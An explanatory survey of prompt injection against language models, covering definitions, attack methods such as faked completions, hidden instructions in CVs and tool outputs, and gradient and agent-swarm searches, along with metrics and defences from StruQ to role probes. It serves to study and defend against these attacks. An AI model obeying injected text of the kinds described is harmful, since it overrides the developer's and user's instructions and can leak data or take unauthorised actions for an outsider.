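# Token budgets and prompt injection: how searched inputs override a language model's instruction boundary, and what trusted prompts can guarantee

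## Instruction boundaries, overrides and token budgets

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker adds text to the model's input that makes the model ignore, change or replace its trusted instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's support assistant to write their homework, even though the developer told it to discuss only deliveries and refunds. An email assistant asked to summarise an inbox might delete messages because one of the emails contains an instruction to delete them. In both cases, the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence, and only its training can keep the stranger's text from overriding the instructions.

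The problem became public in September 2022. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Simon Willison (2022) described how someone had got a Twitter bot for remote work to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer. He hoped that model providers would find a way to separate instructions from user input, and he wanted formal research to show that the separation held. A defence that worked in 99% of cases would not satisfy him, because somebody would eventually find the exploit in the remaining 1%. The time this takes depends on how much searching the attacker can do.

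### How messages become one sequence

A language model reads and writes tokens, such as words or pieces of words (*Model Spec*, OpenAI's 2025 document on how its models should behave). *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains about 100,000. The surrounding software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, until a stopping rule ends the reply.

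The context window is the longest sequence a model can process at once. Instructions, earlier conversation, fetched documents and the reply in progress must all fit inside it. When a conversation outgrows the window, ChatGPT cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts the model still receives.

Applications usually build this sequence from a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, lists three common roles: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for directives on how the model should act. The system message, or system prompt, usually comes first, and the developer means it to outrank what follows. A chat template is the code that formats the list as one sequence,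 with reserved marker tokens between the messages.

Suppose that a system prompt takes 400 tokens, a user's question takes 30, and a web page fetched to answer it takes 6,000. The model receives about 6,430 tokens, plus a few markers for the roles. *Templates for Chat Models*, an older Hugging Face guide, states that all language models work on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in special handling for roles. Any priority the model gives the system prompt is therefore learned in training.

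The model should have learned an order of authority. OpenAI's order starts with fixed root rules, followed by messages from OpenAI itself, the developer's messages, the user's messages, and default guidelines. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the application builder's instructions "developer" messages; here "system prompt" means the developer's instructions.) Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. For example, a user may ask an assistant to carry out the steps in a file, so where a sentence appears does not by itself determine whether the model should follow it.

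The instruction boundary is the intended separation between text the model should obey and text it should only process. The application sets the role of each message, so an outsider cannot simply relabel a web page as a system prompt. But the developer can blur the boundary by accident. OpenAI's user role is also a catch-all for data, so a developer who pastes a web page into a user message as plain text gives the page's author the user's authority. In addition to a role label, a trusted prompt would carry a verifiable mark of who wrote it or what it may authorise.

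### Injection, jailbreak and persuasion

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, splits the model's input into a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and data segments *d*, which include retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memories. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the hostile text in *u*. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in *d*, and the model reads it while working for someone else. Indirect attacks have reached commercial products. The survey cites an exploit named EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

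A direct attacker sees each reply and can revise the text immediately, whereas an indirect attacker may never see how the model responded and often has to test the text on a copy of the system.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the adversary's objective. A jailbreaker, typically the user, wants prohibited content and attacks the safety training meant to prevent it. Damianakis and Psounis define injection by its mechanism, as attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. By their definition, text that makes a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the reply is harmless under any safety policy. A prompt that gets forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there was no instruction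 to override. Getting forbidden content from the support bot may well be both.

Persuasive text is harder to block than injected instructions because it can mislead a model without telling it to do anything. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which studies planted evidence in digital investigations, points out that the detector DataSentinel plants its own instruction and flags any input that displaces it. A false statement doesn't displace that instruction, so the detector doesn't flag it. The instruction boundary stays intact, but the model carries out the investigator's task on a false premise. Such manipulation often fails anyway. In one experiment the paper cites, comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

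The two can occur in the same attack, though. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that their strongest attacking model was better than weaker ones at making an unwanted action look like a step the user's task required. This is a false claim about the task, and it leads to an action that nobody with authority asked for. It seems right to count it as an injection, because the untrusted text determines what the model does as well as what it believes.

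### Becker's definition

Alex Becker gives a mathematical definition that makes the missing instruction the whole of the matter. Let gen be the system's response, S the trusted instructions, U the input and ∅ an empty set of instructions. An injection is then a function *f* such that

gen(S, *f*(U)) = gen(∅, U) for all U up to a large length.

The function *f* rewrites the attacker's input, for example by wrapping other text around it. If S restricts a support assistant to deliveries and refunds, and U is a question about photosynthesis, the assistant answers *f*(U) as the unrestricted system would have answered U. The same *f* must work for essay requests, code and everything else the attacker might send. The length of *f*(U) has to be limited because it shares a context window with S.

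An injection is universal if the equality holds for every S. In an ordinary injection, the attacker may tailor *f* to one set of instructions, but a universal one would strip any application of its instructions, even if the attacker has never seen its system prompt.

Becker also offers a weaker version, in which the equality only has to hold with some probability. That probability can be over requests or over runs. A wrapper might work for 90 of every 100 requests and reliably fail on the other ten, or it might work for every request on nine runs out of ten. In the first case the attacker has to choose requests carefully, while in the second they can simply retry a request that fails.

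His spam filter example shows that whether the formula counts an attack as an injection depends on what "gen" refers to. A mail provider instructs a model to label each email as spam or legitimate, and a spammer adds text to an advertisement that makes the model label it legitimate. If gen is the model, its response under attack is the label "legitimate". Without the instruction S, the model has no reason to produce a label, so its response to the bare advertisement would be different, perhaps a comment on the offer. The two sides of the formula differ, so by the formula no injection has occurred. If gen is the whole mail system, its response is the folder in which the message lands. The advertisement reaches the inbox both when there is no filtering instruction and when the spammer's text gets it past the filter. The two sides are then equal, so the formula counts the attack as an injection.

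Even the second answer depends on a design choice. A cautious provider might quarantine any message that the model fails to label. The system without instructions would then quarantine the advertisement, and the equality would fail again, even though the spammer's success is the same in each case.

### Where the definition holds and where it fails

The definition handles some borderline cases well. If S is empty, the function that leaves U unchanged satisfies the formula trivially, which fits the view of Damianakis and Psounis that there is nothing to inject against without trusted instructions. The definition also separates jailbreaks from prompt injection. Safety training is in the model's weights, not in S, so a model without its system prompt still refuses whatever it refused before. Erasure also accurately describes how some attacks work. Pandya and colleagues reason that a model with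 only the attacker's instructions in its context would follow them unless they were inherently malicious, and they search for tokens that draw the model's internal attention away from everything else.

Randomness is the first difficulty. The same prompt can produce two different replies on two runs, so the two sides of the equation are draws from probability distributions. One can compare the distributions instead and allow a small gap: no set of replies may be more than, say, one percentage point likelier on one side than on the other. Allowing no gap at all would leave the definition almost empty. The tokens of S are still in the sequence, and they nudge the probabilities even when the reply looks the same. Damianakis and Psounis avoid the comparison altogether. In their formulation the attacker has an objective O and looks for a text *x* of *k* tokens that maximises

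Pr[Judge(R, O) = true],

where R is the model's random reply to the context containing *x*, and Judge is a fixed test of whether the reply achieves O against the trusted instructions.

Most attackers also don't need to erase the system prompt's influence entirely. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which a model works through a user's task with a set of tools, which are functions it can call to act on other software. The attacker wants the model to make one call to an unrelated tool. In their example, the user books a tutoring session, the injection sits in the booking tool's response, and the attack succeeds if the model next records a set of blood-pressure and heart-rate values. The call must name the right tool and match the intended arguments almost exactly. The score doesn't depend on whether the system prompt still governs everything else. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark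 for injections that stay close to the user's task, similarly defines each attack by the conditions that constitute the violation and allows the rest of the outcome to stay benign.

Indirect injection, where the untrusted input is a web page or an email and the user's own request belongs with the trusted text, causes the most trouble for the formula. Pandya and colleagues define the problem this way, treating the user's instruction as trusted and one particular output as the attacker's target. If S includes the user's request, gen(∅, U) is the response of a model that has a web page but no task. S also contains the list of available tools, which normally arrives in a system or developer message. An attack that makes an assistant forward a private file depends on that list, so erasing S completely would defeat the attack.

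The equation can also hold when there is no injection. Suppose S tells the model to repeat its input word for word, and *f*(U) is the unrestricted model's answer to U, which the attacker has obtained elsewhere. The equation then holds because the model repeats that answer, as S instructed. Requiring the same *f* to work across different instructions excludes this case, because this *f* would fail against others. For a single S, one would have to limit what *f* may compute.

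Becker's definition is best read as describing the most a direct attacker could gain, which is a reusable wrapper that frees every later request from the developer's instructions. "Override" is the broader term for a successful injection after which the model acts as if the trusted instruction were absent or different. His formula covers the case where the model acts as if the instruction were absent, while the experiments mostly measure cases where it acts as if the instruction were different.

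### What "token budget" can mean

An attacker with a budget of a million tokens could send one injection a million tokens long, or 2,000 injections of 500 tokens each. A limit that stops one of these attacks may not stop the other.

Pandya and colleagues use "token budget" to mean injection length, the number of tokens that the attacker places in the model's input. Earlier evaluations of two defences had let the attacker attach 20 optimised tokens to a handwritten malicious instruction. Pandya and colleagues allowed 25 in their main tests and up to 35 in a study of scaling. Even 25 tokens give an enormous space to search, since a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10 to the power of 125 possible sequences of that length. They also note that text has no natural cap like the one in attacks on image classifiers, where a researcher can limit how far the attacker distorts the picture, because a long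 email with an injection looks like any other long email.

The attempt budget is the number of candidate injections the attacker may test against the target. Kurakin and colleagues ran eight teams of two attacking agents and allowed each agent 20 evaluations, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario. Their attack was black-box, meaning the attacker saw the model's outputs but had no access to its weights. A white-box attacker has the weights and can test candidates on a private copy, so only computing time limits the number of attempts.

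Neither figure includes the tokens that the attacker's own model uses to think up candidates. In Kurakin and colleagues' system, each agent rereads its whole accumulated history before every step, studies a leaderboard of the best candidates so far and exchanges notes with its teammates, and none of this counts towards the 320. The omission is large, because the effort and skill behind each query can differ greatly between attackers. Over the first 150 queries, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when the attacker was the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in 31% when the attacker was the far stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

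Total context length is the length of everything in the window, including trusted text. It can grow without the attacker adding any tokens, as when a conversation runs on for hours. To manage this growth, software that runs long tasks often has the model summarise what has happened and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. The summary can itself subvert the model, which counting the attacker's tokens would not detect. Willison relays a report from OpenAI that some of its models in training had subverted themselves through their own compaction text.

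### Measuring success: ASR and ARR@k

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal within the stated budget. The attack resistance rate after *k* attempts (ARR@k) is the share of cases in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeds. When the budget is *k* attempts, ASR and ARR@k add up to 100%.

Suppose a tester runs ten cases with up to 100 attempts each and stops each case at its first successful attack. Five cases have a successful attack, at attempts 1, 4, 9, 30 and 70, and the other five have none in 100 attempts.

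| Attempts allowed (k) | Cases broken | ARR@k | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 of 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 50 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 100 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

The tester has made 614 attempts in all, and five of them worked, a success rate of about 0.8% per attempt. A vendor could quote that number, and a critic could quote the 50% success rate per case from the same test. Published results use both measures. Damianakis and Psounis report a rate per attempt, with about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public injection contests achieving their objective. Kurakin and colleagues report rates per case. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% at the full budget of 320.

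A single success is weak evidence that the same text would work reliably. If a candidate works on one run in twenty and happens to work when the tester tries it, the case counts as broken, because attack success rate (ASR) measures whether the search found something that worked.

Whether the attacker can revise the text matters as much as the count. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the model and defence it faces. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web-browsing agents, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 adaptive attempts. The attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often on tasks where the attacker wanted only a certain answer (81.43%) than on tasks where the agent had to change something in an application (28.52%).

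The ambiguity of "gen" also affects an ASR. Kurakin and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini models with the external filters switched off, to test the model alone. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with an ASR of 89.4% across scenarios, within 150 attempts. In a second test, the same attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts, an ASR of 7.5%, against the same model on Google's cloud service with all its defences in place. That test also used different scenarios, with openly malicious goals, and allowed far fewer attempts, so the results don't show that the filters alone caused the gap.

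## How a boundary is trained into a model

### Delimiters

The easiest way to mark the instruction boundary is to put delimiters around the untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as material to work on. In 2023, a prompting course that DeepLearning.AI made with OpenAI recommended this as protection against injection. In the course's example, the developer puts triple backticks around a text and asks the model to summarize it. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, defeated this example with two attacks. The first closed the delimited section early by including backticks in the input. A developer can stop that by deleting backticks from the input or by choosing a random delimiter for each request. The second attack contained no delimiters. It supplied a finished summary, so that the task looked complete, and then made a new request,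 which the model carried out.

Willison's explanation was that the delimiters are only more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them differently. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, later measured how well several prompt-based defences worked. Against Llama-7B, a small open model, an attack that faked a completed task succeeded in 96% of cases with no defence, 85% with quotation marks around the data, 83% with a warning in the prompt, and 48% with a worked example of the right behaviour. Repeating the task after the data worked best, reducing the success rate to 39%.

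### StruQ: reserved markers and training to match

The StruQ paper compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases. A database that receives commands and data as one string may run a command hidden in the data. The lasting fix was to change the interface so that the application sends the command and the data as separate arguments. StruQ gives a language model a similar interface. The application supplies a prompt and data separately, and ordinary code, called the front end, joins them into one sequence. The front end inserts reserved tokens used only to mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin. It also deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of these tokens.

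The markers have little effect on the model until it is trained to use them. Chen and colleagues start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). They take a public collection of instructions, data and correct answers, and leave half of it unchanged. In a quarter of the examples, they append an instruction from another example to the data. In the last quarter, they append a fake answer between made-up delimiters, much like Willison's second attack, followed by an instruction from another example. Examples without any data stay unchanged. The target is always the correct answer to the genuine instruction.

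Because the planted instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, the model can't recognise them by their wording and has to rely on their position. An earlier defence, BIPIA, trained its model on handwritten malicious instructions. In the StruQ tests, a simple handwritten attack still succeeded against that model in 54% of cases, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 54% to 26%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned how its training attacks were worded.

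StruQ's developers tested it on 208 requests, with an injection that asked for a fixed word. On Llama-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) of the faked completion fell from 96% to 0%, and no handwritten attack succeeded in more than 2% of cases on either trained model. StruQ barely changed the models' usefulness. Attacks whose wording was found by search succeeded much more often. Injections drafted and revised by a second language model succeeded in 9% of cases on Llama and 36% on Mistral-7B. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses the model's weights to choose tokens, still had an ASR of 58% on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%.

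The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In a separate test without the secure front end, the best of six handwritten attacks succeeded in 41% of cases against the undefended Llama. Training on appended instructions alone reduced this to 16%, and adding the faked completions reduced it to 0%. Training the model to reject any unfamiliar delimiters raised the success rate to 70%.

### What the filter guarantees and what training adds

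StruQ combines two kinds of protection, and only one, a filter that deletes markers from the data, comes with a proof. The filter repeats until a pass changes nothing, because an attacker could hide one marker inside another so that removing the inner one joins the outer halves into a new marker. Every pass that deletes something shortens the text, so the loop has to end, and when it ends no marker is left. If the software produces a reserved token only from its exact string, and all untrusted text goes through the filter, an outsider cannot insert a real marker, no matter how long the injection is or how many attempts they make.

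The proof does not cover what the model does with the marked text. An attacker can write something that resembles a marker, with a typo, different capitals or a word of similar meaning, and the filter lets most of these imitations through as ordinary text. Attacks using them succeeded in 61% to 93% of cases against undefended models and in at most 1% after StruQ's training. The lower rate was measured on 208 requests, not proved, and the GCG results show how much the success rate can rise when an attacker searches for better text.

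Later defences keep this division. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a well-written library stops data from escaping its message type, and focuses on whether the model respects that type.

Training also makes correct labelling more important. *When Context Gets Root*, a 2026 paper on the software around language models, argues that a model trained to respect roles gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label. Training on ordinary chat logs unintentionally builds the same habit, since the replies in them almost always obey the system prompt. If a developer pastes a stranger's web page into the system message, a well-trained model will be more likely to obey the page than a badly trained one.

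### SecAlign: learning which answer to avoid

StruQ trains the model to give the right answer but never shows it the wrong one. Let *x* be an input that contains an injection, *y_w* the answer to the genuine instruction and *y_l* the answer to the injected one. StruQ minimises −log p(*y_w* | *x*). Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this is enough for an image classifier but not for a language model. A classifier has only a few possible labels, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V to the power L possible answers of L tokens, so raising the probability of *y_w* may take very little from *y_l*.

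SecAlign keeps the markers and the filter and changes the training. Each example now holds an input and two answers. The input might ask for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, with a question about dinosaurs planted at the end of the data. The preferred answer is the function and the dispreferred one is the fact about dinosaurs. Both answers are already in the public collection, so nobody has to write attacks or judge replies. The model then learns by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

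−log σ( β · [ log π(*y_w*|*x*)/π₀(*y_w*|*x*) − log π(*y_l*|*x*)/π₀(*y_l*|*x*) ] ).

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets measures how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two answers. At the start it is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the bad answer by 20 and leaves that of the good answer unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.13 with β at 0.1, the value the paper uses. Comparing with the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting far from its old behaviour.

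On Llama-7B, StruQ brought the average log-probability of the bad answers down to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. The difference showed in the attacks. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the weights and recorded the best result of three search methods:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

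Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and general usefulness did not fall. The paper concluded that secure language models might be possible, in contrast to the long failure to secure image classifiers. But a margin averaged over ordinary training inputs does not guarantee a minimum for every input, and an attacker looks for the unusual *x* at which the margin collapses. Pandya and colleagues later broke both StruQ and SecAlign with a search designed around the model's architecture.

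### Meta-SecAlign: a defence that agents can use

The original tests also missed that SecAlign can severely reduce a model's ability to complete agent tasks. The Meta-SecAlign team applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out errands with tools. The undefended model completed 59.8% of tasks, and the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

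One cause was that SecAlign had always planted the foreign instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in its input. In an agent, the system message often contains instructions of its own and the user's request comes after them, so the model treated the request as an injection and returned nothing. Chen and colleagues now put 45% of the planted instructions at the start of the data and 45% at the end, and use faked completions, which have to come last, for the remaining 10%. This change alone raised AgentDojo performance from 15.5% to 84.5%.

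Meta-SecAlign also changed where the training answers come from. SecAlign had used answers from an outdated model, so it taught an old style along with the security rule. In Meta-SecAlign, the model writes its own training answers before the defence training begins. Its answer to the clean request becomes the preferred reply, and its answer to the injected instruction alone becomes the dispreferred one. On SEP, a benchmark that plants instructions in ordinary text, training on answers from the stronger GPT-5 left an attack success rate of 36.2%, against 4.0% with the model's own answers.

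With both changes, the 70B model's ASR fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. No measure of usefulness fell by more than 2.7 points. Performance on AgentDojo rose above that of the undefended model, but only for this Llama model, which tended to loop or fail to call its tools. The model also got better at handling imperative sentences as text. When asked to paraphrase commands without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

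The defence is much less effective against GCG. The ASR on the 70B model was 98.1% without a defence, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. The smaller 8B version had a lower ASR, at 20.7%. Even in its 2026 revision, which adds newer models such as Qwen3.6-27B, the paper states that strong adaptive attacks still work and that prompt injection is not solved. It also covers only attacks through untrusted data, not a hostile user who types into the trusted user message.

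### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and its successors distinguish two kinds of text, instructions and data. A commercial assistant handles more than two, and it can't follow only the most trusted kind. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, ranks system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for a dollar even if the customer asks for that too.

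The researchers created training data in two ways. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed these at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or to refuse if there was no sensible way to continue. Training a model to respond as if an attacker's text were absent is nearly the reverse of Alex Becker's definition of an injection, in which the system responds as if the trusted instructions were absent.

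Some cases needed a simpler rule. If the developer asks for a translation, no instruction in the text can be legitimate, so the model should translate every instruction rather than follow it. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as illegitimate too, but acknowledged that this was provisional. They also trained a second model to write injections into search results, and rewarded it when it confused the first model.

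Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and reported that robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than browsing. Training worked far better than a system message that only described the ranking. The trained model also refused some harmless requests, mostly ones that looked like attacks. The researchers still expected powerful adversarial attacks to succeed.

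GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but OpenAI kept the ranking, trained it into GPT-4o mini, and now publishes a longer order of authority. Academic methods have been slower to add levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (June 2026) notes that earlier published methods stopped at three or four. It trains five, and borrows the rule from computer security that a lower level must not write to a higher one. Five levels give ten pairs that can conflict, compared with three pairs for three levels. The method also penalizes some violations more than others during training, so a tool output that overrides the platform's safety rules is penalized more than a violation near the bottom of the hierarchy.

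### A source label on every token

All these methods use a few marker tokens to show who wrote what. A novel of 150,000 tokens may have one marker at its start, and the model has to use that marker to identify the source of all the text that follows. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead labels every token with its source.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which it looks up in a table. The same word gets the same embedding wherever it came from. Wu and colleagues add a second, very small table with one row each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. If the token at position *m* has source *h*, the model receives

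token embedding(*x_m*) + segment embedding(*h*).

The application supplies *h*, and fine-tuning trains the new table together with the rest of the model. A word in the data therefore has a slightly different embedding from the same word in the system prompt. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a table for four sources adds only 16,384 parameters.

The labels give a guarantee similar to that of StruQ's filter, but more directly. They never pass through the text, so nothing an attacker writes can change them. How the model uses them still depends on training. When the training data contained no attacks, Llama-2-13B resisted 66.4% of handwritten injections with the labels, compared with 50.6% with special delimiters alone. When the training data did contain attacks, both versions resisted nearly all injections that resembled those attacks. For injections in unfamiliar positions, the labels raised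 resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%.

Wu and colleagues worked with single exchanges and models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the labels help little against adaptive attacks. A 2025 method by Kariyappa and Suh, which the Meta-SecAlign paper lists among current defences, extends the idea by strengthening the hierarchy in the model's intermediate layers.

### Activation consistency training

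StruQ and SecAlign are harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering, because both methods train on the model's output, which may include thousands of tokens of reasoning for every example. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) avoids this problem by training on the model's internal state just before it begins to reason.

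They start with pairs of prompts. One contains a task and clean data, and the other contains the same task with an injection in the data. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which close the user's message and open the model's turn. At each of these positions, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called its hidden state. Training minimises

Σ ‖ h(injected prompt) − h₀(clean prompt) ‖²,

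summed over all layers and all shared positions, where h is the hidden state of the model in training and h₀ that of a frozen copy. The model learns to arrive at the start of its answer in the state it would have been in without the injection. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, and the length of the reasoning makes no difference to the training. A second term, computed on harmless prompts, keeps ordinary behaviour in place.

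Shah and colleagues used 500 injections and 500 harmless prompts for each of five reasoning models. For comparison, they also trained the same models to reproduce the outputs they gave to clean prompts, including the reasoning. Both methods brought the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, output training reduced the attack success rate to 4.4% on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for the other method.

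The order reversed when the attacker could adapt, with activation training now doing better than output training. The team used reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for successful injections, and then let it try eight texts per case. It broke nearly every case against undefended models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it broke 57.4% of cases after output training and 37.0% after activation training, the latter being an attack resistance rate after 8 attempts (ARR@8) of 63%. The eight attempts don't include the roughly 19,200 that the attacking model made during training. Activation training also did better on three other models, though neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B effectively. Output training was more robust only on Phi-4-reasoning, where it made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

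Some attacks get through, which isn't surprising because the training aligns about six positions, and each new token of the answer can still draw directly on the earlier injected text. Shah and colleagues tested single exchanges without tools and did not test attackers with access to the weights, so their results can't be compared with Meta-SecAlign's figures for agents or for GCG.

### Can training data cover the inputs?

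Becker doubts that fine-tuning data can cover the space of possible inputs. The public collection behind StruQ and SecAlign has about 50,000 examples, a tiny fraction of the possible injections of even 25 tokens. But models can generalise beyond their training examples. A model trained with StruQ on two crude kinds of attack withstood about a dozen others. Becker's doubt is stronger when limited to searched attacks. A model may generalise well to the attacks people write and badly to those that a search selects because the model fails on them. The gap between 0% and 58% in StruQ's results is what one would expect if that were true.

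Developers can answer that robustness has risen with each generation of models. The Meta-SecAlign tests allow a partial check, since Chen and colleagues ran the same fixed attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5, placing the injection in the output of a tool:

| Benchmark | Setting | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | agent with tools | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent | agent with tools | 22.7% | 0.5% |
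| WASP, attack completed | web browsing | 2.4% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | text processing | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | text processing | 0% | 1.0% |
| SEP | text processing | 37.4% | 52.6% |

The improvement is large for agents, but the newer model does worse on SEP, perhaps because developers have concentrated on agents, where an injection can do the most damage. The figures can't show how much of the gain came from training, because both products may include defences outside the model.

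This argument is also easiest to support with fixed attacks. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, GPT-5.5, an even later model, resisted nearly all the fixed injections but failed against most of the adaptive ones. Kurakin and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks, provide the best support for the developers. The new Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model they tested, though its resistance fell as the attackers made more attempts.

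## Why a model misjudges who is speaking

Labelling a web page as tool output cannot guarantee that a model will ignore a command on the page. The label and the page's text both affect the numbers from which the model computes its next token. The label is therefore only evidence of where the text came from, and other evidence, such as the way the text is written, can outweigh it.

### No separate category for instructions

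In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. StruQ's developers compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older database attack that looks similar. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and hidden text in the CV tells the model to approve the candidate.

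SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database engine never runs data as a command. A language model uses all its text in the same way, to predict the next token. David C argues that marking the data, or training the model to prefer instructions, adds a distinction that the technology doesn't have built in. He concludes that developers may never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

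He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk and damage when the deputy is a language model. He suggests that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

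The argument explains why a model offers no guarantee like that of a parameterised query, but not how often a given model will misjudge who is speaking. A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat two kinds of text differently, as models trained with the markers in StruQ and SecAlign do. How reliably it does so depends on which features of the text it has learned to use.

### How a role probe works

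Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with role probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden state at one token and estimate which role the model associates with that token. The paper covers five roles: the system prompt, the user, tool output, the model's visible reply, and its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning many models write before they reply.

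To train the probes, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of each role in turn. This gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens. The copies of a passage contain the same words, so any difference between their hidden states has to come from the tags. Ordinary conversations would be poor training material because messages with the user tag also tend to be questions and requests, so a probe might only learn to recognise a question.

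At each layer, the probe gives every role *r* a score

*w_r* · *h* + *b_r*,

where *h* is the token's hidden state and *w_r* and *b_r* are learned numbers. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the chain-of-thought role a token's CoTness, and define Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness in the same way. They left the tag tokens out of the training data, so the probe had to find the trace that a tag leaves on the text inside it. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new passages of neutral text and also identified the roles in real conversations, although it had never seen a conversation in training.

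### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the visible replies. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so CoTness should have dropped sharply when every tag was removed, but the reasoning still scored 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and 2% on Userness.

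Ye and colleagues conclude that a text's style and its tag push the hidden state in the same direction, and that style pushes harder. They call the result role confusion, in which text that imitates a role acquires that role's authority. They repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, this time putting everything inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. These are the results for text that users had written:

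| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

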